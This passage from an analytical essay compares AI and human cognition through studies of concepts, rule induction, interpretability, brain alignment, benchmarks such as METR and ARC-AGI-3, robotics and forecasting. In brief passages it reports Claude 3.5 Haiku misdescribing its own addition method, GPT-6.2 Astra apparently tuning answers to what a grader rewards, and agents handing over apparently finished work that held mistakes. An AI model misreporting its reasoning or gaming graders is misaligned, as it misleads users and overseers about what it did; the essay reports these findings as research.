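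The models matched people best on the general properties, less well on the senses and worst on movement. Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work, reports that GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, resembled people more than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text alone. GPT-4 was also stronger than GPT-3.5 in other ways, which could explain the closer resemblance, but the improvement appeared in dimensions related to vision, which suggests that the images helped.

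The inheritance account predicts roughly this pattern, since people write a lot about what is pleasant and very little about which muscles they use to throw. The convergence account also predicts it, as it does for other unwritten skills.

However, a good score on this test would not prove much, because a model can learn to rate "kick" as people do without having a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions an experiment in which researchers trained models on some of the human bodily ratings, and the models' ratings improved substantially.

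Categories also have an internal structure. For example, most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked for this structure in more than 40 models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They first sorted each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, the clusters scored about 0.55 at the models' best layers. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, and word2vec also rivalled much larger modern models.

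The researchers then measured distances such as the one between "robin" and "bird" and compared them with human ratings of typicality. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text.

They also asked how efficiently people and models sort things. They gave each set of clusters a cost:

cost = complexity + distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is. Sorting eight items into two equal clusters gives 1 bit, and putting each item in its own cluster gives 3. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster. Merging clusters lowers complexity but usually raises distortion. The combined total of complexity and distortion was always lower for the models' clusters than for the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compression, while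 people keep apparently inefficient distinctions that help them reason flexibly.

The method may explain part of this result. The clustering algorithm was designed to keep distortion low, which was not the aim of the people who put robins and penguins in one category. The typicality test may also understate what the models know, because a model's stored embedding for "robin" may lack information that the full model would use to answer correctly. The researchers could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they needed access to the embeddings.

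The category boundaries would be easy to inherit, since writers state them outright in sentences such as "a penguin is a bird." Writers seldom say how typical of a bird a penguin is, which may be why the models captured typicality less well.

### Behaviour in experiments

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used a task in which the learner works out the meaning of an invented word, "wudsy". Little training text is likely to resemble this task. For each of 25 sets, the learner sees one to five objects of various sizes, colours and shapes, decides which are wudsy, and then sees the right answers. Of the 112 rules used to define "wudsy", 34 depend only on an object's own features, as in "blue or small", while the other 78 can also depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". An earlier study had collected answers from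 about 22 people for each list of 25 sets.

When only an object's own features mattered, GPT-4 labelled 99 per cent of the last quarter of the objects correctly, and people labelled 93 per cent correctly. When the rest of the set mattered, GPT-4 got 74 per cent right and people got 79. Loo and colleagues then had GPT-4 state its rule before labelling each new set. Some of its final rules are below, with the share of earlier examples that each one fits.

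| True rule | GPT-4's rule | Examples it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Not a circle | A triangle or rectangle | 100% |
| Blue or small | A small triangle or rectangle | 70% |
| A circle or blue, but not both | A large green or medium yellow circle | 71% |
| The only blue object in the set | A small blue rectangle or triangle | 82% |
| One of the smallest in the set | Large, or a medium triangle, or a small rectangle or triangle | 35% |

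GPT-4's final rule was equivalent to the true one for 15 of the 34 simpler rules and for none of the other 78. GPT-4 tended to combine features of the examples it had seen. People may do something similar, but the participants' own descriptions were too vague to check. Copying doesn't easily explain GPT-4's high accuracy, but that accuracy doesn't show that it used a human method.

For years, the best model of how people learn such rules was a program that had built-in logical concepts, such as "and" and "not", and weighed possible rules by their probability. Loo and colleagues trained Gemma 7B, a small Google model, on human answers and compared it with that program. On new lists of objects, Gemma accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in people's answers, more than the logical program. When the researchers trained Gemma on the correct answers instead, it made fewer mistakes but accounted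 for only 58 per cent of the variation.

The closest match therefore came from training a model to imitate people directly. Gemma had learned more than a set of answers, because it matched people about as well on 20 rules left out of its training as on the rules included in it. But those 20 rules reused familiar parts. On rules about the majority or minority colour, which had no counterpart in the training, Gemma behaved almost exactly as it had before the training.

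Wu, Wang and colleagues (*COGGYM*, 2026) compared models with people on a much larger scale. They assembled 258 experiments from 100 papers, on subjects such as moral blame, other people's beliefs, cause and effect, and the behaviour of physical objects. They gave 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, the same instructions and materials as the human participants, and ran each trial ten times. The table shows R², the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's answers account for. The researchers calculated the human figure by comparing random halves of the participants and correcting for the smaller size of each half.

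| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| People compared with people | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Larger models matched people better, but among models with public weights, newer ones had no clear advantage on text or images once the researchers controlled for size. Over the same two years, models approached perfect scores on standard tests of mathematics and programming. Wu and colleagues suggest that current training suits subjects with checkable answers. If so, the reinforcement learning that improved models' mathematics may have done little to bring their everyday judgments closer to people's.

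The evidence that models differ from people because they are better than people is poor. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy. On these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73 per cent and people averaged 79, a gap that could be due to chance. Gemini also resembled people more in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Unreliable experiments don't explain the differences well either. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the studies, their answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

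Gemini matched the participants less closely than one might expect from imitation. It could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but recognising a paper was not significantly related to how closely it matched the participants. Text contains many opinions about blame, but rarely the average rating a group of strangers gave a particular story. Gemini's fit was lowest for physical reasoning with images and video, where written descriptions leave out a lot.

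Repeated runs of a model also tend to give much the same answer, whereas people vary. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tested whether models can reproduce one person's way of thinking. They used a collection covering 217 AI researchers, giving a model a researcher's earlier papers and asking it to reason about that researcher's newest topic. Another AI model rated how closely the logic followed the researcher's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 scored 3.00 with no papers, 2.98 with the researcher's earlier papers and 2.73 with someone else's. Its score rose to 3.41 only when it had the researcher's own papers on the new topic. The model seems to have picked up subject matter more readily than a style of reasoning, although a paper's polished introduction is an imperfect record of how the researcher thought.

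### Internal procedure

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model estimated the total roughly and, in parallel, used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was exactly 5. Only 95 fitted both results. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Claude had learned from human text to explain addition by carrying, but it had not learned to add that way. Its training text would have contained both descriptions of carrying and finished sums, and learning to predict the two evidently produced separate abilities. Its method is partly familiar, since a person may also estimate a sum and then check the last digit. But Claude described its method incorrectly, so asking a model how it reasons cannot establish that it reasons like a person.

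GPT-4's rules for "wudsy" agreed with its labels 96 per cent of the time when only an object's own features mattered. GPT-4 may differ from Claude because it wrote its rule first, so the rule was part of the text from which it then produced the labels. Claude gave its answer first and explained it afterwards.

The same method has revealed more familiar steps. It groups the activity of many neurons into features, each corresponding to one recognisable concept, and traces how one feature leads to another. Keller and Eisenmann describe how, when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active first and then led to Austin. When writing rhyming verse, the model identified possible rhymes before it began the line.

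Training on text prediction rewards a model for producing the right word however it gets there, so imitation did not directly require these intermediate steps. They may simply be efficient, since a network that stores each city's state and each state's capital can answer questions about thousands of cities without memorising each answer separately. However, researchers label and group the features by hand, which could make the reasoning look more human than it is. The method also works only for some prompts.

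Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, thinks language models also resemble people in how habits and rules compete. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he described a version of the Stroop test, in which people have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The habit of reading the word interferes with the instruction. Sripada's laboratory gave Gemma 2B, a small base model, a rule that swapped red and blue, followed by the unfinished sentence "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is".

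The researchers found some pathways in the network that favoured the habitual answer, "red", and others that applied the rule. A long, complicated rule weakened the rule-following pathways, much as extra mental load does in people. The model also reproduced several finer effects that psychologists have measured in such tests.

Gemma is unlikely to have copied these effects from text, because people don't write in a way that displays them. But in any system that has strong habits and can also follow new instructions, the two will sometimes conflict. The result therefore supports convergence on a general solution more than a close resemblance to the brain.

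### Brain activity and organisation

*High-level visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models*, a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, compared a language model with brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people looked at thousands of photographs. According to Clark in *Import AI 424*, the researchers used a language model to turn human-written captions of the photographs into embeddings, then measured the representational similarity between the embeddings and the brain activity. The embeddings predicted activity across the higher-level visual areas, even though the people were looking at pictures, not reading.

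The study does not establish Clark's conclusion that AI systems have as rich an inner representation of reality as we do. Someone had looked at each photograph and written down what seemed important, so the captions already contained the results of human vision. A model that preserved their meaning would match the brain without knowing anything else about the scene. Imitation explains this finding more easily than any of the others.

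Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared how brains and models divide up their work. The human brain uses largely separate networks for language, for formal reasoning such as mathematics, for reasoning about physical objects, and for reasoning about other people. The team looked for the same division in six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks:

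1. They wrote pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.
2. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activity between the two problems by how strongly a small change in that activity would affect the model's answer. This estimates how much the neuron matters.
3. They picked out the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task and measured how far these sets overlapped.
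4. They replaced the activity of one task's important neurons with their activity on the other problem in the pair, and checked how well the model then did on every other task.

Tasks that belong to the same brain network shared 12.9 per cent of their important neurons on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks from different networks. Disrupting the neurons for one task lowered accuracy on related tasks by 26 percentage points and on unrelated tasks by 2.5. The language neurons were the most specialised. Disrupting them lowered accuracy by 20 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on non-language tasks.

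One explanation for specialisation in the brain is that using fewer neurons at a time saves energy. Training doesn't penalise a language model for using more neurons, so Han and colleagues suggest a different reason for specialisation. If the same neurons handled everything, learning about feelings could damage what the network had learned about arithmetic. Any system that learns many kinds of task might avoid this by using different neurons for each kind.

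This result is harder to explain by imitation than any of the others, because text records what people concluded, not which neurons should produce those conclusions. Human writing could still have influenced the division, because people use different words for sums, materials and feelings. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. It is an imperfect control because it is also far smaller than the other models, but direct checks on the similarity of the wording also suggested that word choice did not explain the division.

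The team made no new brain recordings, and for many of the tasks they inferred the human network from earlier research. Two systems can also divide their work the same way but do each part differently. For example, a model could keep its arithmetic in a separate group of neurons, as the brain does, and still add by two parallel routes.

Language and thought appear to be separate in the models, as Fedorenko, one of the study's authors, thinks they are in brains. Lupyan et al. could reply, as they do about brains, that separation in a finished system does not show how that system learned.

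### Readings of the evidence

In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), Shalom Lappin accepts that models equal or surpass people at many language tasks, but argues that they process language differently. In one experiment, for example, people and models rated how natural sentences sound, and the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. The researchers then showed a picture before each sentence. People's ratings hardly changed, but the models' ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, as people's do after they read a passage of text. People apparently disregarded the picture, while the models treated it as part of the context.

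Lappin and Sripada disagree most directly about nested sentences. People struggle with "A man that a woman that a child knows loves ran", and Sripada includes this among the human weaknesses that language models share. Others are recalling the middle words of a list less well than the first and last, and finding an object more slowly when only a combination of features distinguishes it. Sripada thinks that humans and models developed similar mechanisms because both learn by prediction.

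Lappin cites an experiment in which Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, saw only two examples and then outperformed people on almost all the nested sentences. GPT-2 had done worse than chance on some sentences of this type. The linguists Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen attribute such results to memory, since a model can look back at every earlier word while a person forgets some. Both sides could be right about the models they describe. But if stronger models stop having trouble with nested sentences, that trouble is weak evidence of a lasting likeness to people, and greater ability has made the models less like them.

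Lappin also argues that people learn and generalise more efficiently than language models when they reason. The evidence is out of date because it comes mostly from models such as BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o. The planning tests Lappin cites also had no human participants.

Keller and Eisenmann accept that models sense the world and learn differently from people, but they find "striking similarities" in how the two represent and process information. Like Millière and Buckner, they reject the argument that a simple training goal can produce only simple processing. They also object to treating abilities as all-or-nothing.

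One example concerns a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, a person who reads the label will expect chocolate, and GPT-3.5 could predict this. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. Ullman took this as a sign that such models probably do not understand other minds. Other researchers later found that many of these errors disappeared when the question stated that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. The models may have understood beliefs well enough but lacked this knowledge about transparent bags, which is the sort of gap that learning from text would leave.

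Carroll had long regarded such mistakes, especially models' failure to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", as evidence of an alien intelligence. Sripada replied that models receive text as tokens and seldom deal with single letters, so this error reveals little about how they think. Carroll then gave another example. When someone who wants their car washed asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 500 feet away, models tend to recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. Sripada had not heard the question before and admitted to almost giving the same answer.

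## AI's strengths and weaknesses by late 2026, set against the predictions

The models that recommend walking to a car wash can also write software that most people could not. The roboticist Hans Moravec described an early version of this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, in 1988. Computers could already play draughts and do well on intelligence tests, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He argued that evolution had refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning was so recent that people were still bad at it, which made it seem harder than it was.

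The inheritance account instead attributes the paradox to what people have recorded. They write a great deal about chess and tax law and almost nothing about how to walk. The oldest skills are mostly unwritten, so the two explanations, age and the human record, usually predict the same failures. Object recognition is an exception. Sight is far older than writing, yet networks became good at naming objects in photographs soon after people had labelled a million images. That suggests the human record matters more than the age of the skill.

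Researchers now call the uneven pattern of AI's abilities a jagged profile. The phrase comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants who used GPT-4 did better on 18 tasks but were less likely to solve a business problem that looked no harder. But a profile is only jagged relative to some standard. People would look jagged too if we ranked tasks by how hard they are for computers, since people can catch a ball but struggle to multiply two six-digit numbers. Jaggedness is therefore weak evidence that AI thinks in a new way, unless nothing about its training explains the pattern. Gaps that have closed are more informative. If AI caught up only after people supplied examples of that particular task, that favours the view that it inherits human concepts, while catching up without them counts against it.

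### Software and examinations

All three accounts predicted that AI would do well at programming and exams, so its success there is little help in choosing between them. How fast AI improves and where it stops improving are more helpful.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI's progress in software by how long tasks take people. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the agent's time horizon as the human time at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works.

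*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 it grew 180-fold, doubling about every five months. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

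The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more broadly that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people on unrealistic tasks, few of which penalize mistakes and none of which involve working with others.

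Exam scores have risen just as fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check.

Models learned programming languages from human text, including textbooks and billions of lines of working code. But the models that reached time horizons of hours also went through reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can score the result. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

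Tasks with plenty of text but no automatic check help us partly separate the effect of text from the effect of checking. People often discuss who is to blame for an accident, for example, but in the experiments Wu and colleagues assembled, models' ability to match such everyday judgments improved much more slowly than their scores in mathematics and coding. Storytelling shows a smaller gap. In an experiment Lappin describes, people and five models wrote stories for the same sequences of film images, and researchers scored how well each story held together. People averaged 0.50 and the best models 0.45. The models' stories were also more predictable, word by word, than people's.

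METR found a similar contrast when it revised its tests in November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing new tests of AI and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people did. Still, test design improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

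So abundant text was not enough for fast progress. Silver and Sutton's emphasis on rewards predicts this pattern better than any of the three accounts does.

### Puzzles and games that nobody had written about

The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, aim to measure how well a system learns something new. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Most people can do many of these puzzles without practice. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent on the first version in 2024, and in December of that year a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent using a lot of computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, which were made by people.

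ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The designers tried to make the games depend only on knowledge that everyone has, such as the fact that objects persist.

On the inheritance account, AI should struggle with these games, because nobody had written about them. Farrell and colleagues thought AI systems in 2025 were very far from being able to explore a changing world, build a model of it and revise that model, which is close to what the test requires. The first results were consistent with their view. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

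| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

The gap closed within six months of the test's release. GPT-5.6 and Inkling 2 Small did well on the grid puzzles but badly on the games, so skill at the puzzles did not automatically carry over. A grid puzzle shows all the evidence at once, whereas a game player has to decide what to try.

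Part of the rise came from how researchers ran the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent. In the other, the model's hidden reasoning carries over from one move to the next and software condenses long histories, and Astra scored up to 99.9 per cent. It scored 96.7 per cent in the second set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so keeping earlier work seems to have mattered more than reasoning longer about each move. The question of which settings are fair had already come up with earlier models. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects software built for the test.

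Added tools could also close the gap, at least on the public games. In July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a system called Tycho with a score of 100 per cent on them. Tycho has a model write a program that simulates the game. It tests the program against what has happened in the game so far, then uses it to plan. Developers could study the public games in advance, though, so this score is weaker evidence than one on the hidden games.

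Better reasoning also helped. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead in July to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder, and noted that the model translated the games into algebra. Astra invented a shorthand, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" records a planned sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate run where it could write code, it wrote one program to find routes through a guarded maze, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols.

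Whether this counts against inheritance depends on what we think people supplied. Probably nobody had recorded solutions to the hidden games. OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games of its own, but an AI can learn from a game's score without human examples. However, Astra solved the games with algebra, programming and planning, all of which people invented and wrote about at length. Lupyan et al. would expect a learner with those tools to do better than one without them. But if inherited tools work this well on unfamiliar problems, the account can predict failure only where those tools are hard to apply, rather than wherever people left little record.

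### Handling objects

Folding a shirt may be such a case. People can describe the steps but not how hard to pinch the cloth or how to correct a slipping sleeve. The inheritance account predicts that robots will lag until somebody records these skills, and the convergence account predicts that they will improve as their own experience becomes more varied.

Developers have tried both. In 2019 OpenAI used trial and error in a simulator, without human demonstrations, to teach a robot hand to turn the pieces of a Rubik's Cube. After about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the hand finished the hardest scrambles only about a fifth of the time. Physical Intelligence, a company that Levine co-founded, relied mainly on demonstrations. In 2024 it took a model that had already learned from pictures and text and trained it on over 10,000 hours of robot data, much of it from people steering the robots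 by hand. The resulting model could fold laundry, and a 2025 successor tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in.

This is the clearest case for inheritance among the gaps in this section, because the company had to create a human record of skills that nobody had written down. V-JEPA 2 weakens the case somewhat, since it learned to plan simple pick-and-place movements mostly from ordinary video, although picking up a cup is much easier than folding a shirt.

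Using a computer screen falls somewhere between games and shirts. People seldom write down where they click, but software can record clicks and often check the result. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 per cent and taken about 75 minutes.

### Learning on the job

METR compares its human testers to new hires. They had none of the knowledge that an employee builds up over months, such as which colleague to ask, which old code not to touch and what the boss means by a vague deadline. A 12-hour horizon therefore means that an agent can often do a task that would take a capable newcomer 12 hours.

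OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete the company's internal research assignments without help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026 the share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those of four to eight hours. That is fast progress, but an agent with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tests should complete more than half of such assignments. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent reliability rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted.

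Missing context probably explains only some of the difference. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 per cent of those to write software for running finished models, although both kinds of work were done at the same company. They also did better at communication (69 per cent) than at building research infrastructure (43 per cent), which is surprising if programming is supposed to be what AI does best. A likely reason is that real infrastructure has to keep working with everything around it, and a test of one piece of code may miss problems that the code causes elsewhere. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work often contained mistakes that took people a lot of time to correct.

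Sutton thinks a system has to keep learning from its own experience to become good at a job. Most deployed models don't do this, because their weights stay fixed while they work. They rely instead on notes, long conversations and search. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a better way of keeping earlier work can help over a few hundred moves, but there is much less evidence about whether notes can replace learning over the years a job lasts.

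A job also requires knowing what somebody wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user asked for. He suspects that its answers are tuned to what an automatic grader would score highly. These are users' impressions, not measurements. If they are right, reinforcement learning made AI's abilities more uneven in this respect while making them more even in others.

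### Forecasting

Forecasting differs from the other tasks because no training text can contain the answer. If the question is whether a government will fall by June, we have to wait until June to check. On the inheritance account, models should forecast well where history has many similar cases and badly where it doesn't. On the convergence account, they should catch up with people, since both have to model the same world.

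Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points a question. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* gives a lead of 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A 20-point lead is roughly the difference between giving that outcome 61 per cent and 50 per cent, while a 0.26-point lead is roughly the difference between 50.1 and 50 per cent.

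Bots usually search the news, run a general language model several times and average the results. Better models and better tools could therefore both have contributed, and the published comparison does not separate their effects. Resolved questions also make good training material, because forecasts can be scored automatically against the outcomes.

This result fits the convergence account, but the bots and the professionals could have equal averages without thinking alike. For example, one team could be better on elections and the other on diseases. Comparing which questions each team got wrong would test the three accounts better than comparing overall scores.

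### Whether the same tasks are hard for both

The new-kind account makes its most testable claim about difficulty, which is that tasks people find hard need not be the ones AI finds hard. Researchers often test this with a rank correlation. They rank the tasks from easiest to hardest for people, rank them again for the AI, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a task's two ranks and n is the number of tasks. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The failure rates below are invented.

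| Task | People who fail | AI attempts that fail | Rank for people | Rank for AI | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a shirt | 2% | 70% | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Spell a common word | 5% | 1% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Add up a long bill | 10% | 2% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fix a short program | 40% | 5% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Translate a contract | 60% | 8% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Prove a hard theorem | 95% | 20% | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180 ÷ 210, or about 0.14. The shirt alone makes ρ low enough to look like strong support for the new-kind account. Without it, the two orders are identical and ρ is 1. Because ρ depends heavily on which tasks the researchers include, a correlation from one field is weak evidence about another.

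Within software, human difficulty is a good guide. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If p is the probability that a system solves a task, they assume that

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where α is the system's ability, θ is the task's difficulty for AI and β is a constant that they estimate from the data. Every system that attempts a task provides evidence about θ, and the researchers could then compare θ with the time the task takes people. Overall, tasks that took people longer were harder for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes the relationship nearly disappeared, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

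Tasks that take humans a similar amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for AI. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Outside software, the link is often weaker. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found a low correlation between the time a task takes people and AI's success at it, one on understanding videos and the other on a broad range of economically useful work. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of text task and language, and found a rank correlation of 0.52 overall, with individual models between 0.30 and 0.57. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examined the grading of pupils' short answers and found that the questions human graders disagreed on were not reliably the ones models graded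 badly. Human graders disagree when marking instructions are vague, while models are more likely to have trouble with children's spelling.

Researchers have also tested how well models predict what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of the difficulty of test questions with students' results. The correlation was 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.34 for the newer GPT-5. The models' estimates agreed more with each other than with the students' results. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), ten models underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national examination in Brazil. On some tests, however, models' rankings of questions by difficulty can largely match the human order.

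Models that misjudge what students find hard don't necessarily find different things hard themselves, since a good mathematician may also forget what confuses a beginner. But the agreement among models is some evidence against the claim that AI converges on human thinking, because the models seem to have converged on estimates of difficulty that don't match what students find hard.

### How much experience people and models need

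Models need far more data than people to reach a similar level. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times the roughly 100 million words a child has heard or read by early adolescence. This difference may be a sign that models and people learn in different ways, which would support the new-kind account.

The usual reply is that people are born with a great deal of structure, an idea that underlies Karpathy's comparison of pretraining with evolution. Patel objects that the genome is small, which limits how much knowledge that structure can include. But a genome could still hold a tendency to look at faces, to treat things that move together as one object, or to expect other people to have goals. A few such tendencies could greatly reduce the data a child needs, because they rule out most of the explanations that a blank network would have to search through.

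If the reply is right, a fair comparison would give a person and a model something new after both have acquired their basic knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this. Its designers tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players used on each level. Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, although the designers had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it succeeded. ARC Prize concludes that a frontier model tends either to miss how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person.

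So AI seems inefficient at acquiring general knowledge but not at using it, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. Driving is less constrained, and Waymo's software has needed hundreds of lifetimes' worth of driving experience. Astra was also expensive. Its best run cost nearly $19,000, whereas ARC Prize estimates that powering a player's brain for a 90-minute session would cost less than a cent in electricity.

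The difference in data alone can't settle which account is right. The convergence account is about which concepts learners end up with, so it allows one learner to need much more data than another. Evolution may also have given people the basic concepts that any learner would need, in which case a model has to learn from data what a child gets early and from little experience. The argument for a new kind of intelligence would be stronger if a model had as much experience as it could use and still divided the world into different concepts than people do.

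### Which predictions held

The inheritance account was right about handling objects, where robots improved after people recorded the skill for them. If we take it to predict lasting gaps wherever people have recorded little, it was wrong about unfamiliar games. Its defenders can say that the models inherited general tools instead of specific answers, and Astra's algebra supports this. The revision is reasonable, but they would have to say which problems those tools can't solve, or the account will fit any success after the fact.

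The convergence account predicted that gaps would close as training became broader, and this roughly happened in games, computer use and forecasting. Its prediction that better models would also become more like people was less accurate. GPT-5's judgments of question difficulty were less like students' than GPT-4.1's were. In the experiments that Wu and colleagues assembled, larger and newer models did match people better, but this improvement was gradual and much slower than the growth in models' capabilities.

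The new-kind account correctly predicted that AI would have a jagged profile of abilities, but such an uneven record of human skills would have produced one anyway. Its claim that a task's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI held for video and grading but failed for software. Pachocki's statement that machine intelligence "is not directly comparable to human intelligence" is too vague for any test score to contradict.

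The best guide to where AI improved quickly was whether a computer could easily check the result. None of the three accounts, in its pure form, predicted this. The pattern has exceptions, such as OpenAI's agents doing better at communication than at infrastructure, but it suggests a way to test the accounts on AI's remaining weaknesses. If robots learn to fold shirts in simulators that score them, without human demonstrations, the inheritance account will lose its best example. It will gain a new example if AI becomes good at research judgment only after experts write down thousands of their decisions.

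## AI mathematics in 2026: known ideas recombined or new ones

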